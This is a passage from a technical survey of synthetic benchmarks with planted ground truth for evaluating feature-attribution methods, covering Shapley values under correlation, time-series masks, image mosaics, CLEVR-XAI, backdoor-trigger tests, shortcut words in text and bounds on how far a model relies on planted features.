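Correlation can change the correct attribution without changing the rationale. Suppose a model computes f(x) = x₁ and ignores x₂. Both features are Gaussian with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.8, and the row to explain has x₁ = x₂ = 1. To calculate Shapley values, we need the expected output when only some of the features are known. We can draw the unknown features either independently of the known ones or from their distribution given the known values.

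| Known features | Expected output, independent draws | Expected output, conditional draws |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ = 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two options differ only when x₂ alone is known. An independent draw of x₁ has mean 0, while a draw conditional on x₂ has a mean equal to the correlation times the value of x₂, or 0.8 × 1 = 0.8.

Averaging each feature's effect over the two possible orders gives the Shapley values:

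- Independent draws: x₁ gets ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 1, and x₂ gets ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.
- Conditional draws: x₁ gets ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0.8) = 0.6, and x₂ gets ½(0.8 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.4.

For any correlation ρ, the conditional values for this row are 1 − ρ/2 and ρ/2. They match the values for independent features when ρ is 0 and approach 1/2 each as ρ approaches 1.

The independent version measures how the model responds to a feature, and the model does not respond to x₂. The conditional version measures how much a feature's value reveals about the output, and x₂ = 1 is good evidence that x₁ is high. The rationale is {x₁} for both versions, because x₁ can still vary while x₂ stays fixed. Scoring against a mask of x₁ would therefore count 40% of a correct conditional attribution as error.

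Liu and colleagues recommend independent draws for explaining a model's decision, such as the refusal of a loan, and conditional draws for studying relationships in the data. Like altered photographs, independent draws can be unlike anything in the training data. When x₂ = 1, for example, x₁ has a conditional standard deviation of 0.6, so x₁ = −2 is more than four standard deviations from its conditional mean.

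XAI-Bench offers both options, but its main definition is conditional. On a nonlinear additive dataset with ρ = 0.5, scores from SHAPR, a version of SHAP that estimates conditional distributions, correlated at 0.93 with the reference Shapley values, compared with 0.81 for ordinary SHAP, which assumes independent features. SHAPR estimates the same quantity as the reference, so this gap does not show that SHAP calculates its own quantity badly.

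Barr and colleagues saw a similar effect when they gave two informative features a correlation of 0.5 and the SHAP scores appeared to shrink. When they kept the same network but used uncorrelated data as the reference, the scores looked almost the same as in the uncorrelated experiment, so the change had come from the reference data rather than from what the network had learned.

A causal definition gives another answer. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) draws features from a random causal graph, in which some features depend on others, and computes the target from a random 20% of them plus noise. It compares each feature's attribution with its causal effect. In the two-feature example, if x₁ is 0.8x₂ plus noise, setting x₂ to a new value changes the output through x₁. If x₂ is instead 0.8x₁ plus noise, setting x₂ does not change the output. The correlation is 0.8 in both cases, so one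 cannot tell from the data alone which answer is right.

The simplest solution is to draw the informative features independently, which makes the two kinds of Shapley value equal. Anyone who wants correlated features has to choose which kind to use before scoring.

### Time series

For a table, the program usually draws the features and then computes the label. Many time-series generators instead choose the class first and then build a series that contains its pattern. In *xaitimesynth*, Baer writes each series as x = n + f, where n is a background signal and f is the class pattern, which is zero outside one time window. The background can be, for example, noise, a random walk or a seasonal cycle. The package stores the window as a ground-truth mask, which automates step 5 of the procedure.

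Baer's example uses series of 100 time steps with Gaussian noise as the background. Series in class 0 contain a single pulse, while those in class 1 contain a short oscillation, and each pattern covers 30% of the series. The pattern's position is random, so a model cannot use it to classify the series. Because the position varies, each series has its own mask, which makes the ground truth local.

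These masks are approximate. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025) uses bell-shaped pulses whose standard deviation is one sixth of the window. The pulse is below a tenth of its full height in about 28% of the window. The full height is 2 and the background noise has a standard deviation of 1, so those time steps contain almost no evidence, but the mask marks them as relevant.

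Baer, Grau and colleagues made eight datasets, each with one type of pattern (a level shift, a pulse, a sine wave or a trend). The pattern was either twice as high or twice as long in class 1 as in class 0. Averaged over three attribution methods and two types of network, the attributions located the pattern's window better for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets. Incomplete masks may explain part of this difference. If the classes differ only in pattern length, a model can recognise the shorter pattern by where it ends. The background just after that point is evidence for class 0, but it lies outside the mask.

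The exception was the level shift that lasted 30 of 150 steps in class 0 and 60 in class 1, where attributions for class 1 were close to chance. Rescaling may have caused this, because standardising each series separately would lower the background to about −0.57 in class 1 but only −0.31 in class 0.

### Ground truth that resembles the tested methods

*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) uses three tasks with 5,000 rows, 20 features and three classes. In the linear task, each class's score is a weighted sum of the same five features, and the other 15 are irrelevant. The program adds noise to the scores and labels each row with the highest-scoring class. The second task also has five informative features but uses nonlinear scores such as sin(x₀) + x₁². The third has six informative features and uses scores that include products, such as x₀x₁ + x₂. Networks trained on these tasks reached test accuracies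 of 92.1%, 85.1% and 84.0%, respectively.

Each row has its own ground-truth attribution. To compute it, Katakam takes the gradient of the labelled class's true score, multiplies it by the feature values minus their averages, and scales the absolute results to add up to 1. InputXGradient, one of the tested methods, applies nearly the same formula to the network's score. Katakam's own method, AGOP-IxG, does too, but first filters the gradient to keep the directions that are strong across the training data.

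The table gives the rank correlation with the ground truth and, in brackets, the share of attribution on irrelevant features.

| Method | Linear | Nonlinear | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71 (7%) | 0.52 (24%) | 0.53 (40%) |
| SHAP | 0.64 (16%) | 0.51 (41%) | 0.47 (50%) |
| LIME | 0.70 (17%) | 0.36 (62%) | 0.23 (63%) |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 (25%) | 0.40 (45%) | 0.43 (53%) |
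| InputXGradient | 0.52 (30%) | 0.40 (46%) | 0.43 (54%) |

The choice of formula can put other methods at a disadvantage. Suppose the true score is sin(x₀) + x₁², with x₀ = 1.5 and x₁ = 0.8. Gradient times input gives 0.11 for x₀ and 1.28 for x₁. Integrated gradients and Shapley values relative to zero give 1.00 and 0.64, which reverses the ranking of the two features. Both answers are correct under their own definitions, but Katakam would count only the gradient-times-input answer as right.

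InputXGradient came last or nearly last in every task, even though it uses the same formula as the ground truth. It calculates the product of the network's input and gradient exactly, so its errors come from differences between the network's gradient and the gradient of the true score. On the two harder tasks, the networks fitted every training label despite the noise, so they must have memorised some rows, probably using irrelevant features. AGOP-IxG may therefore score well partly because its filter removes sensitivities that the network really has.

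The ground truth also covers only the labelled class's score, although the label depends on all three scores. In the nonlinear task, the score for class 1 is x₂x₃ + x₄, so the ground truth assigns zero to x₀ and x₁ in rows labelled class 1. But raising x₁ far enough would change the label to class 0. A perfect network only needs the right differences between class scores, so its score for class 1 may depend on x₁.

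Amiri, Weber and colleagues, in *Data Representing Ground-Truth Explanations to Evaluate XAI Methods*, tied their ground truth even more closely to one method. They generated data from equations, including a set of 54 loan applications, and tested LIME on the resulting networks. They computed the ground truth by running LIME's final steps on the generated data, with the same similarity measure and type of regression. The comparison tests whether LIME's altered copies of a row are a good substitute for real data points, but it cannot test whether LIME's linear approximation is a good explanation, because the ground truth uses the same approximation.

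## Building images and texts around a planted cause

A label rule for images usually refers to an object, whereas one for a table refers to columns. The program that draws the object also sets its position, size and surroundings. If any of these varies with the class, a model can predict the label without using the planted object. Words inserted into a text can cause the same problem.

The German research centre DFKI lists the usual designs in an online catalogue of explanation tests. Of the works it cites, fifteen build inputs from simple parts, five use mosaics of whole images, and five insert backdoor triggers, which are small marks that change a model's prediction. Shortcut words inserted into text serve the same purpose as triggers in images.

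### Accidental cues and their controls

| Accidental cue | How it can reveal the label | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The object is always on the left in one class | Draw positions independently of the class |
| Background | Each class has its own kind of scene | Use one background, or draw scenes for all classes from the same pool |
| Size | Objects in one class are larger | Draw sizes from the same distribution for every class |
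| Colour statistics | A white square has more white pixels than a white cross of the same width | Vary the sizes so that the areas overlap |
| Pasting artefacts | Only one class contains a patch with hard edges | Add a similar mark to every class |
| Effects outside the mask | An object's shadow reveals its shape | Leave out shadows, or include them in the mask |
| A second image of the target class | It supports the same class from outside the mask | Use each class once, or accept attribution on either image |
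| Unusual words | Only one class contains an invented word | Insert invented words under every label |

Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023), in *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth*, applied several of these controls. In their AIXI-Shape dataset, the label depends on how many circles, squares and crosses an image contains. All the shapes are equally bright, and their sizes and positions are random. In AIXI-Color, every shape is a circle, and the label depends on how many circles have each of three brightness levels. Shapes never overlap in either dataset, because a completely hidden shape would still count towards the label without appearing in the image.

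One way to look for remaining cues is to cover the planted object in every image and train a new model on what is still visible. If the new model beats chance on unseen images, something outside the covered area reveals the label. The cover must have the same shape in every class, because a cross-shaped cover would reveal that the object was a cross.

### Scenes made of simple parts

Oramas, Wang and Tuytelaars (2017), in *Visual Explanation by Interpretation*, made the an8Flower dataset from one 3D model of a flowering plant. They built it in four steps:

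1. They gave one part of the plant a colour that defines the class. One version has six classes, with six colours on the same part. Another has twelve, with the six colours on either the flower or the stem.
2. They turned the plant through a full circle and rendered 40 views of 300 by 300 pixels.
3. They cut five smaller crops from each view and rotated each crop by five different angles, which gave 1,000 images per class.
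4. They marked the coloured part in each image as the ground-truth mask.

Images of every class use the same views, crops and rotations on a uniform background, so position, size and background do not indicate the class. In the twelve-class version, only one class has a red stem, so a red stem determines the label. The flower's usual colour only narrows the class to the six with a coloured stem.

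A third version has balls on the flower in one class and thorns on the stem in the other. If every plant has exactly one of these features, each image has two rationales, because a model can recognise the first class by either the balls or the missing thorns.

Oramas and colleagues trained a network on each version and measured how far the attribution maps overlapped with the masks. Their method had the highest average overlap. It first selects the network's internal filters that best predict each class, a fitting step that the other methods lacked. The task is also quite easy for an attribution method, because each image contains a single plant of a fixed size.

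#### Questions that select the relevant objects

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, used scenes in which only some objects matter. They started from CLEVR, a program that generates artificial scenes and questions about them. Each scene has three to ten objects on a grey surface. The objects have random positions and vary in shape, colour, material and size. The model receives an image and a question such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" and chooses from 28 possible answers. The ground truth comes from the following process:

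1. The program generates 10,000 scenes and records the position and properties of every object.
2. It renders each scene again with the lights off and a unique colour for each object, which shows exactly which pixels belong to which object.
3. It writes each question as a chain of simple functions, such as finding all the spheres and reporting a material, and runs the chain on the recorded properties to get the answer.
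4. It marks the objects selected by the chain as the ground-truth mask.

The dataset has 39,761 simple questions, each about one property of one object. The program keeps a question only if exactly one object fits the description, so the target object is enough to determine the answer. Each scene has about four of these questions, so the mask can change while the image stays the same. A method that highlights every object regardless of the question will score badly.

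Another 100,000 questions can involve counting, comparisons and spatial relations, with chains of up to 24 functions. Arras and colleagues say these questions have no unique set of relevant objects, so they made several masks for each. For a question about the objects that are the same size as a shiny brown sphere, the smallest mask marks the sphere, the next adds the other objects of that size, and a third also adds all the shiny objects.

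The tested model was a relation network, which uses the question to compare pairs of image regions. It answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly. The table gives each method's average mass accuracy on those correctly answered questions, meaning the share of total attribution that falls inside the mask. Guided backpropagation is a gradient method that passes only positive signals back through the network. Grad-CAM produces a class activation map with weights computed from gradients.

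| Method | On the target object | On any object |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 85% | 96% |
| Integrated gradients | 71% | 97% |
| Guided backpropagation | 58% | 72% |
| Gradient | 49% | 66% |
| Grad-CAM | 9% | 32% |

These results use each method's best settings, which Arras and colleagues chose on the same benchmark. Integrated gradients scored 71% with a grey baseline image but only 27% with the usual black one. The method multiplies each pixel's accumulated gradient by the difference between the image and the baseline, so when the baseline is close to the grey of the surface, the surface gets almost no attribution, whatever the network does with it. The uniform background therefore removes an accidental cue but also makes the test easier for this method.

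The masks leave out shadows, which could reveal an object's shape. To check whether this matters, Arras and colleagues repeated the test with only the questions about colour, which the network has to answer from the object itself. The score for layer-wise relevance propagation rose slightly to 87%, and the score for integrated gradients fell slightly to 70%. Shadows therefore probably account for little of the attribution outside the target.

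Integrated gradients places about a quarter of the attribution on objects other than the target. This is an error if the network ignores those objects, but may be correct if the network processes them to rule them out. Attribution may also spread when the network is uncertain. When the network's probability for its answer was above 0.99999, the score of layer-wise relevance propagation rose from 85% to 90%.

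### Mosaics of whole images

In a mosaic, the planted cause is a whole photograph. A researcher joins several photographs into a grid, applies an attribution method to one class, and measures how much attribution falls on the photographs of that class. The mask marking the correct region covers those photographs entirely, so the researcher need not assume that the model uses the object rather than its surroundings.

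Arias-Duart, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues (2021), in *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases*, used grids of two by two. Two of the images belong to the target class, and the other two come from other classes. If R₁ and R₂ are the sums of positive attribution on the target images, and R₃ and R₄ are the sums on the others, the Focus score is

F = (R₁ + R₂) / (R₁ + R₂ + R₃ + R₄).

A map unrelated to the target class scores 0.5 on average, because the target images cover half the area. Either target image can be enough evidence for the class, so the mosaic has two rationales, but attribution on either counts as correct.

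The position of the target images affects the score, even when the photographs stay the same. Arias-Duart and colleagues tested all six arrangements of the target images with Grad-CAM, using 2,812 mosaics for each. Scores tended to be higher when the two target images were side by side or one above the other, probably because Grad-CAM's coarse maps spill over the borders between images. Two adjacent target images share half as much border with the other images as two diagonal ones, so less attribution spills onto the wrong images. Random placement keeps this effect from favouring one class or method.

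Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation were reliable across several networks and datasets. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, produced maps that depended little on the target class. Grad-CAM was among the best methods here but among the worst on CLEVR-XAI, probably because a coarse map can pick out a quarter of an image but not a small sphere. Integrated gradients may have done poorly partly because of its black baseline, which also reduced its score on CLEVR-XAI.

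Arras and colleagues also question whether maps for different classes should differ much in an ordinary image classifier. Such a network detects the features of all classes and separates the classes only near the output, so similar maps may be partly correct.

#### Evidence in the wrong photograph

Mosaic tests rely on the assumption that the evidence for a class lies mostly in images of that class. Böhle and colleagues (2021) used grids in which every class appears at most once, and kept only images that the model classifies with high confidence. The score is the share of positive attribution that falls on the single image of the target class. Uniform attribution over an n × n grid would score 1/n², or 0.25 for a 2 × 2 grid.

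Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, show how this can go wrong with a grid that contains two dogs of different breeds. The network classifies each dog correctly on its own, but in the grid the second dog's features also affect the score for the first dog's breed. Attribution on the second dog therefore correctly reflects what the model uses, but the test counts it as an error. Arias-Duart and colleagues use such cases to find biases in models. A low Focus score alone does not show whether the attribution method is wrong or the model uses unexpected evidence.

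Rao and colleagues removed this ambiguity by changing how the network processes the grid. In their DiFull test, each photograph goes through the network's convolutional layers separately and has its own final classifier. The other photographs cannot affect its class score, so any attribution on them is certainly wrong. The top-left and bottom-right photographs belong to the same class, so a method that highlights everything typical of that class, whether or not it can affect the score, will mark both and fail the test.

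The drawback is an artificial network that nobody would use in practice. A milder version, DiPart, keeps the separate classifiers but processes the grid as a whole, so some information can cross the borders.

The experiments used two networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and 2,000 attributions per method in each test. Comparing all methods at the same layer made the differences between some of them almost disappear. Grad-CAM normally explains only the last part of a network, while gradient methods explain all of it, so the usual comparison gives Grad-CAM an easier task.

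Because the photographs are always in the same positions, researchers can also average the maps over many grids. The longer study *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) groups the maps from best to worst before averaging them. Most methods behaved consistently on most grids but differed a lot in their best and worst cases.

Focus does not count negative attribution, which marks evidence against a class. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) includes it in the score, so a method can also earn credit for placing negative attribution on the photographs of other classes. For methods that produce only positive scores, only the original Focus score is available.

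### Backdoor triggers

A backdoor trigger is a mark that makes a model give a chosen label to almost any image. Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, turned this form of attack into a test of attribution methods:

1. They chose a mark, such as a grey square, and stamped it on training images. The stamped image is x′ = (1 − M)·x + M·Δ, where x is the original image, Δ is the mark, and M is 1 on the pixels that the mark covers and 0 elsewhere.
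2. They gave the stamped images the chosen label, mixed them with ordinary images and trained the network on both.
3. They stamped the mark on test images and kept those that the network then misclassified as the chosen label.
4. They drew a box around the region that each attribution method highlighted and compared it with the true position of the mark.

If the mark counts as one feature, it is the only rationale for the label of a stamped image that originally belonged to another class. The mark determines the label regardless of the rest of the image, and removing it restores the original label. An image already in the chosen class would have two rationales, the mark and the original object. Keeping only misclassified images excludes this case.

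Lin and colleagues trained 36 networks with marks of different sizes, colours, shapes and textures. In half of the networks, one mark led to one label. In the other half, eight different marks led to eight labels. With a single mark, a network might respond to the hard edges of anything pasted onto the image. The eight-mark design partly controls for this because all eight labels come with a mark, so the network has to tell the marks apart. The presence of a mark still separates marked images from ordinary ones, but adding harmless marks to the ordinary images would remove that cue.

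They also placed the marks either in the bottom-right corner or at random positions. A fixed corner can make the test easier for both the network and some attribution methods. The overlap score is the area shared by the true and highlighted boxes, divided by the total area they cover. Occlusion on VGG-16, one of the tested networks, scored 0.54 when a 60 by 60 pixel square was in the corner but 0.10 when the square was placed at random. Occlusion moves its cover in fixed steps, which may fit a corner better than an arbitrary position.

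No method was best on every network. As a second test, Lin and colleagues replaced the pixels inside the highlighted box with those of the original image and checked whether the original label returned. LIME did best on this test for 14 of the 18 networks with eight marks. Larger marks were often harder to remove. For a corner square on VGG-16, LIME restored the label in 98% of images when the square was 20 pixels wide but only 60% when 60 pixels wide.

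In some cases, a method found nearly the whole mark, but the few remaining pixels were enough to switch the prediction. The whole mark is therefore not a minimal sufficient set if each pixel counts as a feature. Several parts of the mark may each be enough, and a map that highlights one of them can be accurate despite a low overlap score. The replacement test is also hard to interpret, because the label will not return until every sufficient part has been replaced.

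### Shortcut words in text

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, inserted invented words into real film reviews and online comments. They used three kinds of shortcut:

- Single token: one invented word means label 0, and another means label 1.
- Token in context: the same two words determine the label only if a third invented word is also present.
- Ordered pair: both words are present, and their order determines the label.

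To create an example with an ordered pair, the program randomly picks a text and one of the two word orders, inserts the words at random positions in that order, and sets the label to match that order. These examples enlarge the original dataset by 20%. The invented words do not occur in the original texts, so no existing example contradicts the shortcut. Random positions prevent the model from learning where the words appear, and because the order is chosen independently of the text, the original sentiment does not help predict the new label.

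A model could still use invented words to identify artificial examples. For the two-word shortcuts, Bastings and colleagues therefore also inserted single invented words into some original texts without changing their labels. For the ordered pair, this control also removes a second rationale. If both words always occurred together, a model could determine their order just by finding the first word without the other before it.

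A different problem with the token-in-context shortcut is that its label can match the review's original label. If a negative review contains the shortcut word for "negative" and the context word, removing the context word leaves the label negative, so a model that reads the rest of the review can predict the label without it. Bastings and colleagues also ran tests in which the shortcut always reversed the original label, which avoids this overlap, and obtained very similar results.

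The trained models predicted at least 99.7% of labels correctly on test sets where every example contained a shortcut. Models trained only on the original data scored 50%, so the high accuracy required both the shortcut and training on it.

The main measure was precision, the share of the k highest-ranked words that belong to the shortcut, where k is the number of shortcut words. For BERT, a transformer language model, ranking words by the length of their gradient vectors gave a precision of 0.99 or more on seven of the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. For an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text in sequence, the same method had a precision of about 0.5 on the six combinations with two shortcut words, which means it found one of the two words on average.

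Small changes in the calculation also affected precision. When Bastings and colleagues averaged the components of BERT's gradient vector instead of taking its length, precision fell to between 0.34 and 0.46. Positive and negative components can cancel in an average. Multiplying the gradient by the input worked perfectly for single words in the LSTM but had a precision of only 0.35 for the token-in-context shortcut in the longest texts. A method's result on a test with one planted word is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform with two.

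### A misleading cue that stops working

The shortcuts of Bastings and colleagues still predict the label in the test data. In Decoy MNIST, the shade of the grey corner swatch matches the digit only during training. Either the swatch or the digit's shape is therefore enough to identify the digit in the training images, but only the shape is reliable in the test images.

The test accuracy gives a rough estimate of how much the network of Ross and colleagues relied on the swatch. A network that used only the swatch would be right on about 10% of the test images, since their shades are random and there are ten digits. A network that used only the shape should reach about 96%, the accuracy without swatches. The actual accuracy of 55% is consistent with a network that used the swatch on roughly half of the images and the shape on the rest. The estimate is rough because a network can also combine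 the two cues within one image.

Breaking the link between shade and digit also helps in choosing the ground-truth mask for individual images. Suppose the digit is a 3 but the swatch has the shade for 7. If the network predicts 7, the swatch is the better candidate for the mask, and if it predicts 3, the digit's shape is. The swatch's corner is random in both datasets, so its position doesn't help predict the digit.

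### Sixteen image designs compared

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, in their 2026 review of sixteen image benchmarks, classify the designs by seven properties. Their table gives these counts:

| Property | Number of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Visual elements | Simple shapes 6, more complex figures 5, real images 5 |
| Position | Random 10, fixed 6 |
| Background | Uniform 6, composed of other material 4, none 6 |
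| Basis of the ground truth | Presence of an element 12, importance set in advance 3, intervention 1 |
| Form of the ground truth | Yes-or-no mask 12, signs or exact values 3, relative importance 1 |
| Works with a user's own images | Yes 5, no 11 |
| Type of score | Spatial agreement 13, three other types 1 each |

The review reports ten designs with yes-or-no masks in its text but lists twelve in its table. BAM, the benchmark with relative importance, pastes objects into photographs of scenes. FunnyBirds, the one that uses intervention, removes parts of artificial birds and measures the change in the model's output. The other fifteen set their ground truth without measuring the trained model's response.

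All five designs that work with a user's own images are mosaics. Four use grids of photographs, and the fifth, BlockMNIST, stacks a digit and an uninformative block. All five use fixed layouts. Only designs with artificial elements place them at random. Mosaics are easy to reuse because they need only a class label for each image, but they don't control what else each photograph contains.

The review's sixteen designs do not include the triggers of Lin and colleagues. A researcher can stamp triggers on any photographs and insert invented words into any texts, but must then train a new model on the altered data. The Focus score requires no retraining, so it can test the same model that a user wants to explain.

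## Making sure a trained model relies on the planted features

When the circle and the square always share a colour, an accurate model may use only the square. Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022) make the same objection in *OpenXAI*, a software library for comparing attribution methods, with an example of four features. The labels depend only on A and B, but A is correlated with C, and B with D. A very accurate model may therefore use C and D, and an attribution that correctly names them would count as wrong. Agarwal and colleagues direct this objection at XAI-Bench, among others, and credit it to Faber and colleagues (2021), who studied graph neural networks.

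### The conditions in OpenXAI

Agarwal and colleagues designed their own generator, SynthGauss, to rule this out. It draws rows from several clusters of Gaussian features. For each cluster, it picks the influential features at random, each with probability 0.25, and gives them weights between −1 and 1. The weighted sum of these features determines the label, and the list of influential features is the ground-truth mask for every row in the cluster. The data have to meet three conditions:

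- The features are independent of one another.
- The clusters lie far apart, so each row clearly belongs to one of them.
- Each cluster has a single ground-truth explanation, with a clear ranking of its influential features.

Agarwal and colleagues say that any accurate model trained on their synthetic data will follow the ground truth, but their theorem covers only "the most accurate model". Their neural network reached 90.32% accuracy and their logistic regression 81.76%. The logistic regression cannot follow the masks of ten clusters because it has one set of weights for all rows. When they score its attributions, they use its own coefficients as the ground truth.

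*T-Explainer* (2024) relies on the guarantee for two models with 83.5% accuracy on data from this generator. That accuracy is too low to show that a model uses every feature. Suppose five independent Gaussian features with mean 0 count equally, and the label is 1 when their sum is above zero. A model that ignores one of the five is still right on about 85% of rows. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) point out that an imperfect model is not guaranteed to agree with the ground truth, and they build their networks by hand instead.

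The clusters also determine which weights apply. By default, the centre of the first cluster has the value 6 for the first feature and 0 for the others, the centre of the second has its 6 on the second feature, and so on. A model needs these features to select the right weights, but each cluster's mask has a 75% chance of omitting the feature that identifies the cluster. Akhavan Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, shows a similar conflict in an example with four clusters, where one cluster's mask omits the horizontal feature although the trained network's nearest decision boundary separates the classes along it. Akhavan Rahnama uses the term "blame problem" for the general difficulty that when an attribution scores badly, either the method or the model may be at fault.

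### Making the rest of the input useless

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, start from real data and weaken every cue except the planted one. For two classes, the procedure is:

1. Keep each original label with probability r and flip it otherwise.
2. Change part of the input according to the new label, for example by adding a watermark to every positive image.
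3. Train a model on the result and measure its accuracy on new examples made in the same way.

A model that does not use the watermark can reach an accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r), even if it recognises the original classes perfectly, so a model that does better must use the watermark. The limit is 80% for r = 0.8 and 50% for r = 0.5, where both labels are equally likely. For more than two classes, the limit is the highest probability with which any original class receives any new label.

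A model can exceed the limit by luck on a small test set, and the binomial distribution gives the probability. With r = 0.9 and 200 test images, a model that ignores the watermark has at most a 0.8% chance of reaching 95% accuracy. With r = 0.5, the chance is practically zero.

The ground-truth mask must also cover places where a mark is missing. If positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom, a model can recognise a negative image by its empty top edge. Zhou and colleagues therefore use the joint effective region, which contains every feature of the input that any of the possible changes would alter.

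### How much reliance accuracy proves

The same argument can be made quantitative. Suppose each input consists of the planted feature S and the rest, R. Let a be the model's accuracy and p the highest accuracy any classifier can reach from R alone. Suppose S is then replaced with S′, drawn from the same distribution as S but independently of the input and its label.

1. For any fixed S′, the model's output depends only on R, so the model is then just another classifier that uses R alone. Its accuracy after the replacement is at most p.
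2. Accuracy has therefore fallen by at least a − p, so at least that share of predictions went from right to wrong.
3. A prediction that goes from right to wrong has changed. The model therefore changes its prediction on at least a share a − p of inputs.

For a = 0.97 and p = 0.50, this share is 47%. If S has two equally common values, that is close to the maximum of 50%, because a random draw leaves S unchanged half of the time. The prediction then changes for at least 0.47/0.50 = 94% of the inputs where S changes.

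Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define model reliance as the expected loss after this kind of replacement divided by the loss before it. A value of 1 means no reliance. If the loss is the error rate, it rises here from 3% to at least 50%, so the reliance is at least 16.7. They also study how much reliance varies among models that predict about equally well. It can vary widely on ordinary data, but with coin-toss labels every model with 97% accuracy has a reliance of at least 16.7 on the planted feature.

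The bound is only useful when p is well below a:

| Dataset | p | a | Predictions that must change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-toss labels | 0.50 | 0.97 | 47% |
| Original labels kept with probability 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 17% |
| Square matches the circle in 95% of images | 0.95 | 0.97 | 2% |
| Square always matches the circle | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Ordered word pairs of Bastings and colleagues | 0.50 | 0.997 | 49.7% |
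| Shapes of Domeniconi and colleagues | 0.17 | 0.99 | 82% |

The fourth row is the extreme form of the OpenXAI objection. The last row assumes that the six shapes are equally common.

### What accuracy leaves open

The bound proves that the model relies on the planted feature, but not that it ignores everything else. For example, in the images where the two shapes have independent colours, a model could compute the score 10s + 9b, where s (for the circle) and b (for the square) are 1 for red and −1 for blue, and predict label 1 when the score is positive. It is always right, because the circle's term determines the sign of the score. Replacing the circle with a random one changes half of its predictions, which is the maximum. But the square moves the score almost as much as the circle does, so a correct attribution gives it 9/19, or 47%, of the total. Scoring that attribution against a mask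 of the circle would count the square's share as error.

Accuracy limits how often the rest of the input, R, can change the predicted label. If the planted features S alone determine the true label and R is independent of S, two inputs with the same S can get different predictions only if at least one prediction is wrong. For a model with accuracy a, redrawing R therefore changes at most a fraction 2(1 − a) of the predictions, or 6% for a = 0.97. However, many attribution methods explain a continuous score, and accuracy does not limit how much R can change that score.

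High confidence also doesn't show which features a model relies on. If the score is 100s + 90b and a sigmoid function converts it to a probability, the model always gives the correct label a probability above 0.9999. The square (b) should receive 47% of an attribution for the score, but almost none of an attribution for the probability, so a researcher has to check the same quantity that the method explains.

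Domeniconi and colleagues count any attribution to the background as an error because the background does not predict the class. However, the background could still affect their networks' scores.

### Results on bird photographs

Zhou and colleagues applied their procedure to pairs of bird species that a network often confused. For each species, they used 1,000 photographs for training, 100 for validation and 100 for testing. They then made five kinds of change that could plausibly enter a dataset by accident: blurring the edges of the image, darkening its centre, shifting the colours in a stripe, adding noise to a stripe, and adding a watermark.

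In the main experiment, they trained 100 networks with coin-toss labels and changed only the positive images. Without this change, a network could predict only about 50% of the test labels correctly. Test accuracy exceeded 95% in 70% of the runs, so at least 45% of these networks' predictions must depend on the change. For these networks, they measured mass accuracy within the joint effective region, using absolute attribution scores, and expected values close to 100%.

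None of the five methods (gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) reached this consistently. SHAP did best, averaging 69% when the region covered 40% of the image; a uniform map would score 40%. The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network detects watermarks and predicts the negative class by default when it detects none. Methods that alter the input, such as LIME, can also hide an existing watermark more easily than create a missing one.

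Three further experiments varied one condition at a time:

- During training, attribution to the region should rise as accuracy does. Only SHAP on watermarks showed this clearly.
- When they made the changes more or less visible, most methods showed no consistent trend. SHAP gave more attribution to more visible watermarks, although the less visible ones are those that people most need help to find.
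- When they raised r from 0.5 to 1, the original bird became more informative, so attribution to the changed region could fall. SHAP followed this pattern on watermarks, and gradient maps did so only for images that contained one.

For the last experiment, they used Shapley values to set a minimum for the changed region's share of the attribution. With a nearly perfect model, the region alone raises accuracy from 0.5 to 1, and adding it to the rest of the image raises accuracy from at most r to 1. These two gains average at least (1.5 − r)/2. Dividing by the total gain of 0.5 gives the region a share of at least 1.5 − r, which is 100% for r = 0.5 and 70% for r = 0.8. A method can fall below this minimum without making an error, because the calculation divides up accuracy over the whole dataset, whereas the tested methods divide up the model's score for one image.

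The main experiment is stronger but inconclusive evidence against the methods. Zhou and colleagues argue that features outside the region cannot matter much in a network with over 95% accuracy, but the example with the score 10s + 9b shows that high accuracy does not guarantee this. A network might also detect blurred edges by comparing them with the sharp centre, which would make some attribution to the centre correct. Swapping the birds while keeping the change would have shown how much the rest of the image affected the score.

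### Results on beer reviews

For text, Zhou and colleagues labelled 12,000 beer reviews positive or negative at random, with equal probability. They then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. In two harder datasets, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label. The articles in the other half were all changed to either "a" or "the", chosen at random.

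The first method tested was attention, which assigns each word a weight when a network combines the words into one representation of the review. Some researchers read these weights as attributions. The networks exceeded 97% accuracy on all three datasets. The table gives the average share of attention over 11 training runs.

| Articles that match the label | Relevant articles | Irrelevant articles | Other words |
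|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10.3% | none in the data | 89.7% |
| First half only | 15.9% | 5.9% | 78.2% |
| Second half only | 12.0% | 12.6% | 75.4% |

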